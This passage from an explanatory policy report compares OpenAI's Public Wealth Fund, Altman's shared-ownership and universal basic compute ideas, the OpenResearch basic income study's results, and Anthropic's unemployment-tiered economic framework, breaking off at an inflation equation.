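OpenAI gave no tax rate, timeline, target size for the fund or rule for seeding it, and it named no authority to run it. Even a well-designed fund needs clear rules for how it is run. The Hoover Institution points out that Norway still argues about which companies its fund should exclude, although many regard the fund as the best-governed of its kind. The automatic benefits have a similar gap. Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* asks who would measure the disruption and who would decide when the safety net should expand.

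Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", or marketing presented as policy. It noted, for example, that OpenAI's plan to help workers start AI-based businesses states no role for state or federal government. The criticism applies less well to the income proposals, which require Congress to pass taxes and fund benefits. But the paper leaves nearly all the difficult choices about those proposals to legislators.

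OpenAI had anticipated this complaint and described its ideas as a starting point for others to "build on, refine, challenge, or choose among through the democratic process". That is a fair answer on tax rates, which Congress sets. It is less convincing on the fund, since OpenAI would contribute to it and could have said what it was willing to give. By July OpenAI was discussing a government stake in the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

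OpenAI asked for outside help with the details. It offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models, and planned discussions at a new OpenAI Workshop due to open in Washington in May. OpenAI reported that by June 9 it had received more than 400 responses and had stopped accepting new ones through its public inbox.

One project that OpenAI later chose to fund addresses the missing triggers. A commission run by two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, will describe low, moderate and high levels of disruption and match measurable signs of each to a set of policies. The OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $250 million to a separate program, in which Siddarth and Zaremba suggest that tax rates and dividend formulas could also adjust to indicators such as the labor share. This would extend triggers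 from benefits to the taxes that pay for them.

OpenAI has been slower to turn the proposals into requests to lawmakers. Its June 3 policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) directly supports worker training, AI literacy and help for small businesses that adopt AI. The public fund, tax changes, portable benefits and automatic safety nets appear in a single sentence, as parts of a "more ambitious" agenda that the company is committed to developing with policymakers.

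## Altman's move from basic income to shared ownership

About three weeks after OpenAI proposed its Public Wealth Fund, Altman told Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic that he believed in universal basic income less than he used to. He had promoted the idea for ten years and helped pay for a large American experiment with it. But he had also been proposing forms of shared ownership since 2017, so his view had changed less than it sounded.

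### The 2016 announcement and the first ownership plan

In January 2016 Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, announced that it would fund a study of basic income. He wrote in *Basic Income* (2016) that technology would keep eliminating traditional jobs and creating new wealth, and that he was fairly confident the United States would eventually adopt some version of the policy. He wanted to know whether recipients would play video games or create new things, and whether they would produce more economic value than they received. The study would not cover basic income's effect on the cost of living.

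Altman also supported basic income for a moral reason. He thought equal opportunity was impossible without some form of guaranteed income, and that in 50 years it would seem ridiculous that society had used the fear of going hungry to motivate people.

By the end of May 2016, Altman had hired Elizabeth Rhodes as research director and was planning a pilot in Oakland, as he reported in *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (2016). The main payments did not start until late 2020.

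In the meantime, Altman proposed something closer to ownership. In a 2017 blog post, *American Equity*, he suggested giving every adult citizen a yearly share of US economic output. Each person would get a few hundred dollars at first, and total payments would grow to between 10 and 20 percent of GDP once output per person had doubled. Ten percent of today's GDP would be about $11,000 per adult. People would receive money rather than stock, but the amount would rise and fall with the economy, and Altman compared it to owning a share in America.

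### "Moore's Law for Everything"

In March 2021 Altman turned this idea into a tax plan. The title of his essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", refers to the decades in which computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman (2021) hoped AI could make housing, education and food cheaper in a similar way, because labor makes up much of their cost. But if the price of many kinds of work fell toward zero, income would go to the owners of companies and land. He concluded that the government should tax those assets instead of wages.

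Each year, his American Equity Fund would collect 2.5 percent of the market value of every company above a certain size. Companies would pay in shares, most easily by issuing new ones. After ten years, a company's original owners would hold about 78 percent of it. The fund would also collect 2.5 percent of the value of all privately held land, in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive both shares and dollars from the fund each year.

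Altman estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started with US companies worth $50 trillion and land worth $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in value, and subtracted 15 percent because the taxes would make these assets less attractive to own. A 2.5 percent levy on the remaining $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion, or roughly $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. By the same arithmetic, about $8,500 of the payment would come as shares and $5,100 as cash. The cash comes to $425 a month, and anyone who needed more than that for rent would have to sell stock.

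Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, delay them or move them abroad, while their market value is harder to hide. He also thought that people who own shares in a company want it to do well, so a nation of shareholders would want the economy to grow.

Altman saw that taxing companies on their market value would encourage them to pay shareholders money that they might have invested in growth. A company that pays out $10 billion is then worth about $10 billion less, and would owe the fund $250 million less each year.

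The tax rates would start low and reach 2.5 percent only after the economy had grown by half. The United States had taken 13 years to grow that much in the period up to 2019. Altman expected AI to speed up growth, but if it didn't, the full payment would arrive later than his ten-year estimate implies. He also wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rates, so that voters could not keep raising their own payments. He would ban people from selling or borrowing against future distributions, because otherwise someone in debt could trade a lifetime of payments for a lump sum.

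Altman acknowledged that redistribution would not work if housing, health care and college kept getting more expensive. Land is especially difficult because AI cannot make more of it. He expected land values to double, which would raise more tax revenue but could also make homes more expensive. He argued that the tax itself would hold land prices down compared with other investments.

### The OpenResearch study

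When Altman published the essay, the basic income study was in its fifth month of payments. OpenResearch, a nonprofit lab that operates independently of Altman and OpenAI, was running it. Altman and OpenAI had together contributed more than $24 million, according to The 19th (2024). The South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily wrote that Altman had reportedly raised $60 million in total.

From November 2020 to October 2023, two nonprofits paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The people who got the larger amount were chosen at random, so the researchers could attribute later differences between the groups to the money. Participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in Texas and Illinois, including in and around Dallas and Chicago. Their household income in 2019 could not exceed three times the federal poverty line. It averaged about $29,900, and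 the larger payment raised it by roughly 40 percent.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the effects on work. The figures here come from its January 2026 revision.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the larger payment |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | 1.3 fewer |
| Share employed | 63% | 4.1 percentage points lower |
| Individual income per year, without the payments | about $33,000 | about $1,800 lower |
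| Average spell without a job | 7.8 months | 0.8 months longer |

Participants' partners cut their hours by about as much as the participants did. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. The estimated employment effect is 2.3 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using employers' reports to state agencies, but those reports leave out most gig work and self-employment. The researchers prefer the combined estimate of 4.1.

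The drop in hours came mainly from people who left their main job, rather than from everyone working slightly less. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so did not clearly increase. Altman had asked in 2016 whether people would sit around or create new things. On average, recipients seem to have taken a little more leisure without creating much more.

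OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that recipients spent an average of $310 a month more than the control group. The 19th lists increases of $67 for food, $52 for rent and $50 for transportation, and says recipients also spent about 26 percent more helping others, usually relatives. The $310 is about a third of the extra $950 they received. Some of the rest replaced lost earnings, and people tend to underreport their spending in surveys.

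Three years of cash payments added little to recipients' lasting wealth. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*, estimated modest gains in savings and other assets, but recipients also took on more debt, so their net worth barely changed. This gives some support to the case for giving people shares instead, but recipients who were free to sell their shares might have spent that money too.

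The effects on health were also disappointing. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that stress and food security improved a great deal in the first year, but the gains then faded. Recipients went to hospitals, emergency rooms and dentists more often, and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. Yet surveys and blood tests showed no improvement in physical health, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even small gains on many measures. The study was much less informative about deaths, which are rare at these ages, and its results were compatible with no effect or with a reduction of as much as 79 percent.

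Other American pilots look somewhat better for employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute paper, counted at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomized trials with published employment results, the payments raised the share of people working by an average of 0.8 percentage points. But the 122 pilots paid about $12,000 per recipient, compared with $36,000 in the OpenResearch study, and a smaller payment gives people less room to cut back on work.

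An advocacy group's memo, *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (Economic Security Project, 2026), is even more favorable, reporting that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 percent of programs. It relies partly on participants' own accounts and on studies without random assignment. Many pilots took place while the job market was recovering from the pandemic, when some participants would have found full-time work anyway. The OpenResearch results deserve more weight because that study compared recipients with a large control group that lived through the same recovery.

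### From 1,000 recipients to a whole country

The study is good evidence against the fear that most low-income people will stop working if they get $1,000 a month, but it is weaker evidence about a permanent payment. Vivalt and colleagues explain that the nonprofits told participants when the money would end and reminded them repeatedly in the last year. Someone who will need a paycheck again in three years has a good reason to stay employed. A much larger payment, like Musk's universal high income, could also have a much larger effect on work, since few households can live on $12,000 a year.

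The study also could not show what happens to prices and wages when everyone is eligible. A thousand people spread across 19 counties are too few to affect rents in Dallas. If every tenant had another $1,000 a month, landlords might charge more, and employers might have to raise wages to keep staff. The study also did not raise anyone's taxes to fund the payments. Vivalt and colleagues note that further research would have to examine such effects.

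Mass unemployment would change the results in ways that are hard to predict. Low wages were rising quickly during the study, and people who wanted work could usually find it. When jobs are scarce, someone else may fill the job of a person who quits, so total employment might fall very little. The reduction in work, the main economic drawback of the payments in the study, would then matter less. But a laid-off office worker with a mortgage would need far more than $1,000 a month, and the study provides little evidence about how middle-income families would cope.

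A newer project, the AI Dividend, comes closer to that situation. Asia Business Daily reports that two nonprofits launched it in March 2026 and that it pays $1,000 a month for a year to 25 to 50 workers who have lost jobs or income because of AI. That is too few people to reliably detect an effect as small as 4 percentage points.

Finally, none of the participants received shares, so the study cannot show whether ownership works better than cash. The study probably did not cause Altman's change of view. He proposed an alternative to basic income in May 2024, two months before OpenResearch published its first results. He may have seen them early, but TechSpot reported at the time that he described them as positive and still saw benefits in basic income.

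### Universal basic compute

Altman's alternative was universal basic compute. On the technology investors' podcast All-In (*In conversation with Sam Altman*), he wondered whether everyone might get a slice of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to something like cancer research, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. He thought this might be worth more than money because each person would own "part of the productivity", as quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

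Altman did not explain how shared ownership would work. One possibility is that AI companies would reserve part of their data center capacity and credit it to personal accounts. A shop owner could use her credit to run an AI bookkeeper. Someone with no use for the credit could sell it to a drug company, which would use the capacity for research.

Whether this would cover his rent depends on the price of tokens. Suppose he gets 500 million tokens a month and sells them at $2 per million, for $1,000. Altman has also said that the cost of AI falls about tenfold each year, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says AI prices will drop 10x yearly*. If the resale price fell as fast, the same tokens would bring in $100 a month after one year and $10 after two, while his rent would not fall with it. In July 2025 Altman spoke at a Federal Reserve conference about intelligence becoming "too cheap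 to meter", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported. If that happens, hardly anyone will pay for his spare tokens.

A fixed percentage of all computing capacity would keep its value better, because better chips and software would produce more tokens from the same percentage. Its value would depend on how much the world spends on AI. If buyers spent $1 trillion a year and the public received 40 percent of capacity, each of the world's 8 billion people would have a share worth $50 a year. If only Americans took part, each share would be worth nearly $1,200 a year.

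It is also unclear who would set the price. In 2025 Altman suggested giving every person a trillion tokens, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. At $1 per million tokens, each person's share would be worth $1 million on paper. For eight billion people, the total would be $8 quadrillion, about 70 times the world's yearly economic output, so the price would have to collapse.

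Even with smaller allotments, millions of people might need to sell just before rent was due, and large buyers could wait for prices to fall. AI companies would also have a lot of influence, since they would be selling their own capacity in the same market. The government could require them to buy tokens back at a guaranteed price, but that would amount to a basic income funded by AI companies.

Universal basic compute makes more sense as a guarantee of access. Altman worries that if AI remains scarce and expensive, rich people will bid up the price and get most of it, Asia Business Daily reports. With an allotment, a student or a small business would have some AI however high the price rose. But the allotment would also sell for the most when AI was scarce. A person who sold it to pay rent would lose the access Altman wanted to protect, and the rich would end up with the computing power.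 A ban on resale would prevent that, but people could then no longer use the allotment to pay rent.

### From "basic" to "extreme" wealth

Altman discussed ownership more broadly on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, where he described two possible futures. In one, powerful AI is free and makes everyone more productive, so people can prosper without owning any of it. In the other, most of the gains go to the owners of AI, and society demands a new way to share them. He preferred "universal basic wealth" to basic income for the second case, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*. He then decided "basic" was too modest and called for "universal extreme wealth".

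Altman no longer thought that monthly checks alone would be good for people. He believed people want some say in the future and a stake that grows over time. The OpenResearch study neither confirms nor refutes this psychological claim. Recipients' well-being returned to the control group's level after the first year, but shareholders might get used to their dividends just as quickly.

Altman argues for shared ownership without assuming that work will disappear. In 2021 he wrote that people always find new jobs after a technological revolution, though many of these jobs would not create much economic value in today's sense. He suggested that people might spend their time on activities such as caring for others and appreciating art and nature. On Von's podcast he said that people from past centuries would think today's podcasters and technology executives were only entertaining themselves,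 although the work feels meaningful to those who do it. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) also quotes him as saying that "no one knows what happens next".

That August he was more cheerful, and said he would feel like the luckiest kid in history if he were 22 and just leaving college. Fortune (2025) contrasted his optimism with signs that the job market for recent graduates had weakened while the overall market looked healthy. His optimism is compatible with those signs if good new jobs appear later, but that would not help someone who graduated in 2025.

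People would still need another source of income even if new jobs appeared. If AI produces most goods and services, work that people do mainly for meaning may pay badly. Altman's forecast therefore fits a world in which people still have jobs but live partly on income from what they own.

### The Atlantic interview and Altman's reasons

In the interview with Thompson, Altman said a fixed cash payment could be useful and was in some ways a good idea. But he thought the next phase of AI, in which the balance between labor and capital shifts, would require people to share in the gains. He was open to doing this through company shares or computing power. Asia Business Daily, drawing on Business Insider's report of the interview, concluded that he had not rejected basic income outright.

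One of Altman's reasons is that a fixed payment does not grow when AI makes the economy richer. Inflation can also reduce what it buys. US consumer prices rose about 18 percent during the OpenResearch study, so the last $1,000 bought roughly what $850 had bought at the start. If the economy doubled, a person with a fixed payment would fall far behind the owners of AI companies, while a person with shares might keep up.

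This is a good argument against a fixed amount, but not against cash. Congress could raise the payment with prices, as it does with Social Security, or tie it to GDP, as Altman suggested in 2017. With shares, the payment would rise without a vote in Congress, but it could also fall when the stock market fell.

His other reason is that shared ownership would give people a common interest in AI's success. But equal shares cannot give everyone the same interest when some people lose far more to AI than others. A retiree has no job to lose and would gain from higher share prices. A worker who lost a $60,000 job to AI and received the $13,500 a year that Altman projected in 2021 would still have lost more than three-quarters of her income.

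The argument is more persuasive as a point about power, which Altman had raised in Washington in March. Workers whose labor is no longer needed cannot gain much by striking, but shares would still give them a legal claim on profits. Public policy would have to get the shares to them. In June, Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) described a plan in which AI companies would donate stock to start the Public Wealth Fund.

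## Amodei's proposal for public support that grows with unemployment

Amodei would begin with fairly modest measures and add larger ones if unemployment rose, whereas Musk and Altman want to give everyone something, whether or not they lose their jobs. By the time of Musk's April post, Amodei had been warning about job losses for almost a year and had suggested a tax on AI companies.

### The 2025 warning and the token tax

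In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He described a possible future in which medicine cures cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and a fifth of people have no job.

The unemployment forecast implies far more job losses than the one about entry-level jobs. Suppose one job in ten is an entry-level office job. If half of those disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise from about 4 percent to about 9 percent. Reaching 20 percent would also require heavy losses among experienced workers or outside offices.

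The forecast's five years run until May 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. Amodei later complained that some critics had missed the time range and thought he meant AI was already displacing workers. He agreed that it probably was not. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

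Amodei also floated a "token tax" in the 2025 interview. He suggested that whenever someone used an AI model and the company made money, "perhaps 3%" of that revenue would go to the government, which would redistribute it. He acknowledged that the tax was against his economic interest.

Under such a tax, the government would collect $30 when a law firm spent $1,000 on an AI model. Because the tax applies to revenue, AI developers would owe it even in years when they made no profit. In January, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had told investors it was on track to break even by the end of 2028. The tax would also take a large share of the profits of companies with thin margins. A company that earned $5 on every $100 of sales would lose $3 of that profit unless it raised its prices.

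Axios suggested that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. To raise even $1 trillion a year, a 3 percent tax would require about $33 trillion in annual AI revenue, which is more than the US economy now produces.

### Why new jobs might not replace the old ones

Amodei explained his forecast in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers of powerful AI. The essay uses farming to show how workers have usually adapted to machines. Better plows made farmers more productive and raised their pay. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over parts of the job, and farmers did more of what remained. Eventually machines did nearly all the farm work, and people moved to factories and later to offices. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, but farming now needs only 1 or 2 percent of the workforce.

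Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same path as earlier technologies, partly because it is improving much faster than they did. He acknowledges that speed alone would make the transition more painful but would not prevent an eventual recovery. His case for lasting job losses depends more on the range of things AI can do. A junior analyst who loses a job in finance might normally move to consulting or law, which require similar abilities, but AI could disrupt all three at once. It could also do many of the new jobs that would otherwise have replaced the old ones.

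Retraining looks less promising for two further reasons. First, Amodei thinks AI is moving up from less skilled to more skilled work in each field, so it may do the most harm to people with lower intellectual ability, which training cannot easily change. Second, people usually fill the gaps a machine leaves in a job, but AI developers look for those gaps and train the next model to close them, often within months.

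Amodei considered reasons he might be wrong. Companies may adopt AI slowly, physical work may stay with people for longer, and customers may prefer a human for some services. He thought these would mostly delay job losses. Economists also point to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in the operating room. Amodei replied that if AI were thousands of times more productive than people, the trouble of dealing with people might outweigh the gain, and their wages could be very low in any case. But his reply assumes that AI becomes plentiful. If computing power stayed scarce, companies would have a reason to save it for the most valuable work and pay people to do the rest.

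The remedies Amodei proposed in January included better data, generosity from the wealthy and reassigning workers instead of laying them off. He thought a problem this large would ultimately need progressive taxes, under which richer people pay a higher share of their income. These might be general or target AI companies. He warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version of the tax, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

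### The Jevons paradox

On May 5, at an Anthropic event in New York, Amodei sounded more hopeful. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century British economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper steam power had so many new uses that total demand for coal grew.

Amodei said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). Suppose AI cuts the time a lawyer needs to prepare a contract from 40 hours to four. If lower prices bring in ten times as many clients, her firm still needs all its lawyers, but if they bring in only four times as many, the firm needs 40 percent of them.

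So the outcome depends on how much more people will buy when a service gets cheaper. Many small businesses that now go without legal advice might pay for it at a tenth of the price, but few families would file more tax returns. The outcome also depends on AI leaving some of the work to people. If AI took over the last four hours as well, more demand for contracts would create no more work for lawyers.

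Amodei's emphasis in these remarks changed much more than his reasoning. He had used the same argument in January, with the same 90 and 10 percent, to describe what happened in farming before explaining why AI would probably be different. In May he again warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg presented the remarks as a change in Amodei's story, and suggested that sounding optimistic had become more useful to him while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

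### The June 10 essay

In his June essay, Amodei returned to the possibility that lasting job losses are "an intrinsic property of the technology". He called such losses undesirable and dangerous, and thought policy should try to prevent them before compensating people for them.

He therefore first proposed that governments use their own records to track where AI was displacing workers. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude, but no AI company can see those government records. He then proposed incentives to keep people employed, such as wage insurance, tax breaks for companies that avoid layoffs, training grants and better systems for matching workers with employers. He was willing to accept some waste in these programs because he expected AI's productivity gains to cover it.

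Long-term income support would follow only if the job losses were large and permanently reduced the demand for labor. It could be a universal basic income, which the government could fund by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax. Amodei did not define "relevant", which might mean only companies that develop AI or also those that profit from using it. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, but not the token tax.

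Economists usually worry that higher taxes will slow growth, but Amodei thinks this will matter less if AI makes growth very fast. In January he suggested that the economy might grow by 10 to 20 percent a year. At 10 percent it would double in about seven years. If new taxes cut the rate to 8 percent, it would double in nine, a delay most people could accept. But if AI took many jobs while adding only a little to output, there would be much less to share, and a tax that slowed growth would hurt more.

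### Anthropic's three levels of unemployment

Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework on the same day as Amodei's essay. The framework groups its recommendations by how badly AI disrupts the job market, and it gives unemployment thresholds, which the essay does not.

| Unemployment | Main purpose | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Prepare, and give people a share of AI's gains | Capital accounts, wage insurance, retention tax credits, training grants, easier job licensing |
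| About 10% | Support people through a severe shock | Longer unemployment benefits, payments for basic needs, help for the hardest-hit industries |
| Above historical peaks | Replace lost wages for much of the workforce | Long-term income support, funded by new taxes |

Anthropic thinks the measures in the top row make sense now in almost any scenario, even with unemployment below 5 percent. It also wants the government to start modernizing the systems that deliver unemployment benefits, create a small unit to track AI's economic effects, and require AI developers, including Anthropic, to report on how customers use their models and what happens to workers.

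Brookings, a Washington think tank, called Anthropic the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework. OpenAI's April paper covered much of the same ground but left the thresholds for others to set. Anthropic had earlier published a list of policy ideas for different scenarios, which it said were not necessarily its own positions. That list included taxes on automation as an option for moderate disruption, while the June framework includes taxes on AI use only at the highest level.

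### Capital accounts, wage insurance and retention credits

A universal capital account is an investment account that the government opens for every person. Anthropic wants to build on the new federal accounts for children, which Musk has promised to add stock to. It would make them permanent and extend them first to young adults entering the workforce and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain, move or earn a professional credential. The accounts could also hold shares in AI companies, while in June the existing accounts could hold only index funds, which own a little of every company in a broad group.

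AI shares would work as insurance, though imperfectly. If AI took over a bookkeeper's job, the companies behind it would probably be doing well, and her shares might be worth more when she needed the money. But AI companies could compete away their profits or lose their value in a market crash while their products kept replacing bookkeepers.

Anthropic did not propose an amount. If the government deposited $1,000 at the end of each year for a 22-year-old and the money earned 5 percent, she would have about $5,500 at 27 and $33,000 at 42. The $5,500 might pay for a training course, but it would not support her for long. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would do little for people who lose their jobs soon. It wants to start the accounts before any disruption is visible so they have time to grow.

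Wage insurance, which OpenAI had also proposed, would help sooner. In his essay, Amodei described it as covering the full difference between a worker's old and new pay, but Anthropic recommends a time limit and a cap.

Suppose an insurance clerk who earned $56,000 loses her job and finds another that pays $40,000. A program that covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, would pay her $8,000 in the first year and $2,000 in the second. Her income would be $48,000 in the first year, $42,000 in the second and $40,000 after that. The payments would give her time to adjust her spending or work her way up to better pay.

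The program can pay for itself if she returns to work sooner. If she accepts the offer after six weeks instead of drawing $450 a week in unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, the state saves $9,000 in benefits, and her extra 20 weeks of work bring in about $2,400 in payroll taxes. The total, about $11,400, exceeds the $10,000 payment. But if she would have taken the job after six weeks anyway, the government spends $10,000 without changing what she does.

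Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance raised employment enough to cover its cost, but notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American program served workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Younger office workers displaced by AI might respond differently, and the payments could not speed up anyone's return to work if no jobs were available.

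Under Anthropic's proposal, a company that adopted AI could claim a retention tax credit for several years if it kept workers and moved them into substantially different roles. For example, an insurer might train its claims clerks to investigate fraud.

As with the incentives OpenAI suggested, some of those jobs would have survived without the credit. If the insurer moved 300 clerks and claimed $5,000 for each, the credits would cost $1.5 million. If it had already planned to move 200 of them, the credits would have saved only 100 jobs, at $15,000 each. Requiring a substantially different role excludes companies that change nothing, but not companies that had already planned the change.

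Anthropic acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive companies, and it cites widespread fraud in a pandemic relief program as a warning. It still includes them because research suggests that slowing job losses can reduce the harm to workers. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, raises another problem. The credits protect people who already have jobs, while AI may do much of its damage by reducing hiring. A graduate who hasn't found a job gets nothing from a credit for keeping staff, and would benefit more from training grants and capital accounts.

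### At about 10 percent unemployment

At 10 percent unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work. Anthropic's priority at that point would be extending unemployment benefits, which most states normally stop paying after 26 weeks. The existing federal extension program often starts late and does not treat all states alike, so Anthropic suggests an automatic extension that would apply equally across the country.

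Anthropic cites research on the Great Recession and the pandemic to address the risk that long benefits might discourage people from looking for work. The research found that extending benefits had little effect on job searches and helped families keep paying for essentials. That evidence is most relevant when jobs are scarce, as they would be here. However, a uniform national rule could still extend benefits in a state where employers were struggling to fill jobs.

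Longer unemployment benefits would still miss people who have never held a job. Anthropic therefore proposes monthly payments for basic needs to people whose benefits have run out and to first-time job seekers who can show that they have searched without success. People who take jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care, teaching and child care, would receive more.

Anthropic would also support government rules and incentives to slow the displacement of workers if it happened faster than the economy could adapt. It wants the rules to apply to every company, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Anthropic wrote about how quickly companies adopt AI, although Windfall Trust described this as conditional support for slowing AI development. A government could regulate adoption without slowing research.

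The cause of unemployment matters for these rules. If a banking crisis pushed the rate to 10 percent, longer benefits would still help, but restricting companies' use of AI would do nothing about the crisis. Officials would need evidence that AI was responsible, which is one reason Anthropic emphasizes measurement so heavily.

### Beyond historical peaks

Anthropic does not specify which historical peak would mark the highest level. US unemployment reached 14.8 percent in April 2020, during the pandemic, and about 25 percent in 1933, during the Great Depression. Gizmodo used the Depression as its reference point. The measures that would apply at 18 percent are therefore unclear. Duration may also matter, since Anthropic describes unemployment at levels "never before sustained", and the 2020 spike passed within months.

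At this level of unemployment, people might go without work for years. Anthropic proposes to keep extending unemployment benefits but gradually move everyone toward the same amount. Someone receiving $800 a week and someone receiving $400 might both end up with $500. Anthropic argues that basing payments on past earnings becomes harder to justify after several years. A common payment would also make it easier to switch to a basic income. With unemployment at 25 percent, paying $500 a week to everyone out of work would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of current federal spending.

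Anthropic would also expand wage insurance at this level, with a higher cap and a longer time limit. But it expects to phase out some of its earlier measures if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, because they could tie people's incomes more closely to their jobs when society may need to loosen that link. For people who still wanted jobs, it would use part of the gains from AI to create more paid work in areas such as teaching and care.

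Borrowing could cover a temporary rise in unemployment, but Anthropic thinks permanent support would need new revenue. Its options include a higher capital gains tax, consumption taxes and levies on AI use, which could be based on tokens, computing power or revenue. Amodei's token tax remains one option among several, but without the 3 percent rate. The money might reach people through a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund, larger capital accounts or workers' stakes in AI companies.

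Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario", and Gizmodo called the framework "a concept of a plan". Admitting uncertainty is reasonable, since nobody has run an economy with record output and record unemployment, but people would depend most on public support in that situation. Amodei's essay points out that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes enormously, which is a reason not to wait. Congress could write the tax law in advance and let it take effect only if conditions became bad enough.

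### What the unemployment rate would miss

The official unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. Suppose a hypothetical town has 1,000 people in the labor force and 50 of them are unemployed, a rate of 5 percent. AI then eliminates 100 office jobs. Sixty of the workers take lower-paid jobs, 25 stop looking and 15 keep searching. The town now has 65 unemployed people in a labor force of 975, so its rate is 6.7 percent. One worker in ten has lost a job, but the town is still well short of Anthropic's second level.

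Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because it is familiar, regularly measured and closely tied to the health of the job market. It recognizes that people may keep working while their pay and security get worse, so it says governments should also watch wages, the labor share, the number of people in the labor force and the number who want more work than they have. But it set no thresholds for these measures and did not explain what should happen if wages fell sharply while unemployment stayed at 5 percent. Wage insurance would cover part of the gap because it would be available from the start, but only people who had changed jobs would qualify, not those whose current employer cut their pay.

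Windfall Trust suggests that hiring and labor force participation might be better signals. Hiring can fall before companies lay anyone off, so tracking it would give the government more time. But hiring can also fall for reasons other than AI, such as high interest rates, so a trigger based on hiring alone might start payments too easily.

### Anthropic's $350 million

Alongside the framework, Amodei's company committed $200 million to research and $150 million to a national fellowship program. The total is about one dollar per US resident, and none of it is general income support.

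The research money goes to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which grew out of a program that Anthropic started in 2025. That program offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025). Anthropic's *Economic Research* describes a move to much larger grants, including grants to pilot untried policies. If the OpenResearch cash study cost the $60 million that Altman reportedly raised, the fund could pay for about three studies of that size. The fund could test whether wage insurance gets young office workers back to work sooner, a question that existing studies do not answer. A pilot could not reproduce an economy with 25 percent unemployment, so it would reveal less about the proposal's highest level, where Anthropic is least certain.

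The fellowship, Claude Corps, will place 1,000 early-career workers with more than 400 nonprofits for a year to help the nonprofits use AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* reports that fellows will earn $85,000 plus benefits and do not need a degree, and that the first 100 were due to start in October. Salaries for all 1,000 would take $85 million of the $150 million budget. Host organizations will also receive $10,000 each, according to The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches ‘Claude Corps’ With $150M Pledge*.

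These are real jobs for the group that Amodei worries about most, but they last only a year. The program also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, since fellows will teach hundreds of organizations to use its product. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) quotes a critic's remark that "the fox can't guard the henhouse" in its headline. The full $350 million equals about 0.04 percent of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation.

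Anthropic also wrote that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share" of future taxes, but it did not name a rate. Windfall Trust proposed a clearer test of Anthropic's intentions, based on whether the company would share equity with the public in its initial public offering. Anthropic had not promised to do so at the time.

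## Whether large federal checks would cause inflation

Anthropic expects permanent income support to need new taxes. Musk thinks the government could create the money instead, because AI and robots would increase output faster than the money supply. Economists have a simple equation for the relationship he has in mind:

MV = PY

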